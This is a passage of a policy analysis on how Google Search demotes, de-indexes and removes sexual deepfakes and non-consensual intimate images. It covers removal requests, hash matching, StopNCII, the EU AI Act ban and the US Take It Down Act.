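Victims' advocates objected in May 2024 that the sites still appeared in Google's results. According to The Star, Google responded that it was "continuing to decrease the visibility" of such material and developing more safeguards. Google was trying to reduce how often people come across sexual deepfakes, while the advocates wanted to stop people from finding them at all.

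Demotion helps considerably with the first aim, but it does not stop persistent searchers, including the customers who keep hosting sites in business and boys who want a fake of a classmate. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, October 2026) tested what could still be found by using a custom Google search to look up all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures or similar material. The search linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to such material, though only eight appeared in fakes that were still online. Because it covered only chosen sites, the search shows what Google kept in its index, but not how prominently an ordinary search would display it.

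For 22 of the members, Shultz and colleagues found "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudify tool beside the politician's biography or official portrait. These pages name a target and link visitors to a tool for making a fake, but they don't contain one, so a policy built around removing fake images is poorly suited to them.

In an August 2025 letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, American state attorneys general made the same point about suicide helplines as Kristof (State Attorneys General, 2025). They added that a search for bomb-making instructions generally leads to encyclopedias and government pages. Searches for sexual deepfakes and nudify tools instead led to the material itself and to lists of the best apps, with no warning beyond an occasional blurred thumbnail. Forty-seven attorneys general from both parties joined the campaign, according to a release from their national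 association, *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (NAAG, 2025).

They asked for less than the advocates had. They wanted the companies to describe their existing measures and commit to further action, such as warnings and steering users elsewhere. They expressed the "utmost respect" for the companies' First Amendment free-speech rights and did not ask Google to de-index anything. Their comparison supports changing what a query returns, but it is a weaker argument for warnings. A helpline may reach someone in despair, but a warning is less likely to stop a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate, because he already knows she would object. Goldstein-Street's *WaState moves to stop spread of deepfake porn online* reported that Microsoft declined to comment on the letter and gave no reply from Google.

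Digitalt Ansvar wants search engines to de-index websites and addresses that openly advertise sexual deepfakes. Where that is legally or technically impossible, it would accept steep demotion, possibly with warnings. This limit addresses much of Google's concern about demoting consensual work, because a reviewer can rely on a site's own description instead of judging each video, but it would miss a tool advertised as a photo editor. Shultz and colleagues propose an even narrower rule, under which search engines would remove every result for a domain once the authorities had seized it. Google would not have to judge sites itself, but most of the sites that victims complain about would stay in the results.

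A site's owner can evade de-indexing by moving the site to a new address, but can evade demotion just as easily the same way. Search engines supply 43% or more of these sites' visitors, so de-indexing would still deprive the sites of many customers.

### The Danish complaint and the EU ban

Digitalt Ansvar took its case to a regulator in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines with more than 45 million EU users to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence, and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps against them. The organisation doubts that demotion alone is effective enough. It conceded in its 2025 analysis that this is hard to judge, because Google's results contained slightly more of the problematic links than before but ranked them lower.

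The Danish regulator passed the complaint to its counterpart in Ireland, where Google has its European headquarters. In November 2025 Digitalt Ansvar still had no outcome to report, and no decision appears to have become public since. The Irish regulator could not settle the complaint's main point alone, because only the European Commission can enforce the largest search engines' duty to reduce systemic risks.

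Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the legal text, which forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system. The ban covers systems built for the purpose and those that can readily be made to produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

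The ban covers marketing a nudify tool, putting it into service or using it, and a search engine that lists one does none of these. Google therefore has no new duty to demote or de-index anything, and the ban does not cover hosting sites that only publish finished videos. It is likely to affect search indirectly. The Digital Services Act defines illegal content broadly enough to include offers of an unlawful service, so it is now easier to argue that a page of links to banned tools is a systemic risk than it was when Digitalt Ansvar complained.

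Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has begun asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these apps from spreading on their platforms. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) gives 8 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

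## Removal requests and what they leave to victims

Google can demote a page without a complaint, but it generally removes one from its results only after somebody asks. Requesting removal has become easier since 2024, but it still begins with a person searching for sexual images of herself.

### From the first search to Google's decision

Suppose a nurse called Julia hears from a colleague that a search for her name brings up a fake nude picture of her. Somebody made it from a holiday photograph and posted it on a hosting site.

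In September 2025, Julia would have had to collect the address of each offending page and of the search results that linked to it. Google's help page on fake pornography asked for these addresses one per line, up to 1,000 in a single form. It also asked for screenshots and encouraged applicants to cover the explicit parts. Google reviewed only the addresses listed in the form.

Google opened a shorter route on 10 February 2026, which Wong (2026) describes in *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*. Julia can click the three dots on an image, choose "remove result" and then "It shows a sexual image of me". She can send several images in one request and track it on a single page. The route also covers artificial imagery, according to Google's *Get help removing explicit or intimate personal images*. But it starts from a picture in the image results, so a video listed among ordinary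 web results presumably still needs the longer form. In August 2026 Google was still asking for links in its guide to removals.

According to the guide, Google aims to review a request within 48 hours. Gail Kent, Google's director of government affairs for search, described the review to British MPs in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024). The applicant confirms that she is in the image, that it is intimate and that she is not sharing it commercially. Kent said Google believes anyone who ticks the box for non-consensual imagery, and that reviewers check only that the picture is intimate and not, for example, a picture of a dog. If Google refuses the request, it gives a brief reason and she can apply again.

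When Google approves a removal request, it may remove the page from all its search results or only from searches that contain the person's name, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing. The second option would keep an employer who searches for Julia's name from finding the page there, but people could still find it through other searches.

### Filtering and the search for copies

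After a successful request, Google can also filter explicit results from similar searches about Julia and look for duplicates of the image. People shown in real images already had both protections when Higham announced in July 2024 that Google was extending them to fakes.

The fullest account of how removal requests work is a letter that Mark Isakowitz, a Google vice president, wrote to a group of US senators on 29 October 2024. Isakowitz (2024) said that if a request concerned a search for someone's name plus words for leaked nudes, Google "may filter explicit results for that query going forward". Since February 2026, applicants have had to opt in to the filter. Leaving the choice to them makes some sense, because Kent said that some people want an image removed only from particular searches. Filtering a name can also hide the lawful work of a namesake. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz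 (2026) tried 100 invented names on sites known for sexual deepfakes and leaked pictures, and seven turned out to belong to real adult performers.

The search for duplicates matters because images spread. Kent told the committee that 90% of the NCII images people report have duplicates, usually about 30. Without automatic matching, Julia might have to find and report every copy.

Google finds the copies by comparing hashes. The strictest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it matches only identical files. A perceptual hash records roughly what the picture looks like, and changes little when the picture is slightly altered. In a simplified version, software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Saving the picture at lower quality might change two of the 64 digits, while cropping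 or mirroring it might change 25. If the software treats up to ten differences as a match, it catches the lower-quality copy but misses the cropped or mirrored one. A limit of 30 would catch both, but would also start to match pictures of other people.

Isakowitz said that Google's own hashes catch duplicates of "the vast majority" of the NCII it removes on request. He conceded that people alter images to evade matching, and that the system may miss "near-duplicates" that look much the same to a person. He did not say how much alteration it tolerates.

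Sexual deepfakes add a difficulty that better matching cannot solve, because whoever made the fake of Julia can put another holiday photograph through the same nudify tool and get a new picture with an unrelated hash.

| What else is online | Does duplicate matching catch it? | Does the filter on her name help? |
|---|---|---|
| The same file on another site | Usually | Yes, in similar searches |
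| A cropped or mirrored copy | Sometimes | Yes, in similar searches |
| A new fake from a different photograph | No | Yes, in similar searches |
| Her ordinary portrait beside a link to a nudify tool | No | Doubtful, since the portrait is not explicit |

The filter probably helps more with deepfakes than the matching does, though Isakowitz warned that automated systems cannot catch every explicit result.

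None of this deletes the picture from the hosting site. In its letter and its replies to applicants, Google directs them to the sites, which do not always cooperate. David Wright runs the South West Grid for Learning (SWGfL), the British charity behind StopNCII and the Revenge Porn Helpline. He told the committee that sites take down more than 90% of what the helpline reports. In one case, though, a man had extorted images from more than 200 victims. The helpline reported 162,000 images, and about 4,000 were still online nearly three years after he was sentenced. For pictures like these, removal from search may be the only protection the victim can get.

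### StopNCII and Google's long refusal

A removal request deals with an image that Google already lists. StopNCII was built to act earlier, when somebody is threatening to post a picture. The victim selects the file on her phone or computer, and the service computes a hash there, so the picture never leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which compare it with what their users upload. If an upload matches, the company's usual moderators, human or automated, review the image. If they judge it to be a non-consensual intimate image, they mark the hash as verified for all the other companies.

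Facebook and Instagram were the first members, because Meta had helped to build the system. When TikTok and Bumble joined in December 2022, people had already created over 40,000 hashes, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *SWGfL welcome new industry partners TikTok and Bumble to StopNCII.org* (2022). Engadget's *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing* lists Reddit, Snap, OnlyFans and Pornhub among later members and calls Google's absence strange. Bing joined in September 2024. Two months later Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, told the MPs that Microsoft had used the hashes to remove more than 350,000 images from Bing's index in six months. Those six months evidently included testing before the announcement.

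Former employees told WIRED that Google had held out against StopNCII for years. Kent gave the official reason in evidence in November 2024. She said a hash comes without context, so Google doesn't know which search terms led to the image, which pages carry it or whether it is intimate. She argued that StopNCII was designed for social media and that a search engine needs more information. She also worried about the effect of automatically removing a picture "related to current events".

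MPs understandably found this hard to follow. Search terms do help Google filter similar queries, which justifies keeping the request form but not refusing hashes, since Google could have used both. A company that finds a match can look at the image before acting, so it need not remove a picture of a dog by mistake. As for consent, Google already takes the word of anyone who fills in its form, and Gregoire said that Microsoft had chosen to trust StopNCII's users in the same way.

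Technical difficulty is not a convincing explanation either. Wright said OnlyFans had needed about 80 hours of engineering to connect to the system. Connecting a search engine is a far bigger job, but Bing had done it with a much smaller share of the market. YouTube, which Google owns, had by then joined a sister service for images of children, as Isakowitz told the senators.

On 17 September 2025, Google changed course and promised to begin using StopNCII's hashes "over the next few months" to find and remove images proactively (Hunt, 2025, *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*). The Star reported that Google was still testing the technology and would not immediately appear on the official list of partners.

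Google does not appear to have publicly confirmed that Search now uses the hashes, or to have published a count of removals like Microsoft's. By August 2026 its removal guide described StopNCII as an organisation that "partners with Google and other platforms", but a partnership can exist before the matching starts. Wong's announcement in February 2026 does not mention the service.

Reports also disagree about whether StopNCII helps with deepfakes. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* says that it does not work for AI-generated images, while Wright told the MPs that it makes no distinction between real and synthetic ones. Wright is the better authority on his own service, though he told The Star that a hash will not catch an entirely different image. Julia could therefore submit the fake once she had a copy, but she could not block it before somebody made it. StopNCII's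 main advantage is that people can act before an image spreads, which mostly helps those who fear the release of a real picture they already have.

### What the 48-hour laws require

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated forgeries, with penalties of up to two years in prison. According to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026), the act also gives "covered platforms" 48 hours to remove flagged material. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, but this requirement doesn't cover altered copies, which hashes tend to miss.

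The Act defines covered platforms mainly as services that provide a forum for users' own content. YouTube fits that description, but a general search engine lists other people's websites, so the deadline probably does not bind Google Search. The definition also covers services that regularly publish or make available NCII as part of their business. This wording more naturally describes hosting sites, though someone could try to stretch it to a search engine.

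The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists Google among the bill's supporters. Google aims to review removal requests within 48 hours, which resembles the legal deadline, but that deadline is binding and applies to the removal itself.

Britain has also introduced a 48-hour removal rule, according to Shultz and colleagues. It is less certain whether the deadline covers search engines. Britain's Online Safety Act does regulate them, and Kent told the MPs that Google has to report to Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the act, so such a duty could build on an existing relationship. The EU sets no fixed deadline. Its data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, but Shultz and colleagues complain that for search results this right works "one URL and one person at a time".

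### Seized sites that stayed in the index

The OECD's *US and International Authorities Seize Deepfake Porn Sites Targeting Famous Women* (2026) reports that American, French and Italian authorities seized two sites hosting deepfake pornography of famous women in June 2026. Prosecutors called it the first seizure of web domains under the Take It Down Act, according to TechSpot. Visitors to the old addresses then saw a law enforcement notice.

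Agora Digital, a German think tank, used the seizure to test how quickly Google updates its index. Between 16 and 20 July, Shultz looked up 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU on 160 sites. He found 47 records from one of the seized domains more than a month after its seizure. Before he published, the Manhattan District Attorney seized eight more domains, which Shultz said ended the exposure of 19 politicians in his study.

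The follow-up audit suggests that the problem had not ended completely for politicians as a group. In searches from 26 to 30 September, Shultz and colleagues found results from seized domains for 26 members of the European Parliament. The results came from the site seized in June for ten of them, and from domains the New York prosecutors had seized for ten. The pictures were no longer at those addresses, but a search result could still connect a politician's name with a site known for sexual fakes.

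Both audits used custom searches of chosen sites, so they show that the entries were still in the index, but not how often ordinary users saw them.

It is still hard to see why the entries were there. Google normally drops a page when its crawler finds that the page no longer exists, but a domain that redirects to a police notice may not send that signal. In 2025, Google told victims on its help page to use a separate tool for content that had disappeared from a website but not from the results. After police closed her abuser's site, a woman might therefore have had to file another request, about a page that no longer worked. Google's usual reasons for caution don't apply here, because removing these entries would not hide consensual work or require Google to judge anyone's consent.

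### The burden of finding and reporting

Google's best argument for relying on requests is that an image does not show whether the person in it consented to its publication. A photograph that a couple published happily can look exactly like one that a former partner posted in revenge, and Kent said that somebody has to tell Google which it is. This argument is persuasive for real images but weaker for sexual deepfakes on sites that advertise them as such, and campaigners base their demand for de-indexing on those sites.

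The second argument is that people abuse reporting systems. Gregoire said that Microsoft finds nothing to act on in 50% to 60% of the material users report, and that some reports come from bots used to suppress news. Her figure covers many kinds of reports, so the share for NCII could be quite different. Kent had no figure for Google. False reports justify checking a request before granting it permanently, but they don't explain why the image has to stay visible during the check.

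Several MPs asked why Google could not hide a reported image first and review it afterwards. Kent replied that Google did not want legitimate information to go missing. But Google already blurs explicit images by default, so it has software that detects them. It could hide a reported image at once if its software classified it as explicit, and leave other images, such as news photographs, in place until a reviewer had looked. Some people would maliciously report images of adult performers, who would lose search visitors for a day or two. That would harm the performers, but probably less than leaving a fake of Julia under her name for the same time would harm her.

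Adam Dodge, who founded the advocacy group End Technology-Enabled Abuse, told The Star that even joining StopNCII "still puts a burden on victims to self-report". WIRED's Paresh Dave told Sy and colleagues that some companies charge thousands of dollars to find a client's images and send the removal notices. If a small firm can search for its clients' pictures automatically, Google could presumably offer something similar to people who ask for it. Google would need their clear consent, because comparing their faces with pictures across the web is itself a serious privacy risk.

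Even a perfect removal form cannot help people who do not know that a fake exists. StopNCII cannot help them either, because they cannot make a hash of a picture they have never seen. Most of Julia's protection depended on a colleague telling her.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the process serves those who do apply. Kent told the MPs that reviews were "definitely quicker than a week" and offered to send precise data later. PPC Land noted that the February 2026 announcement gave neither approval rates nor average review times.
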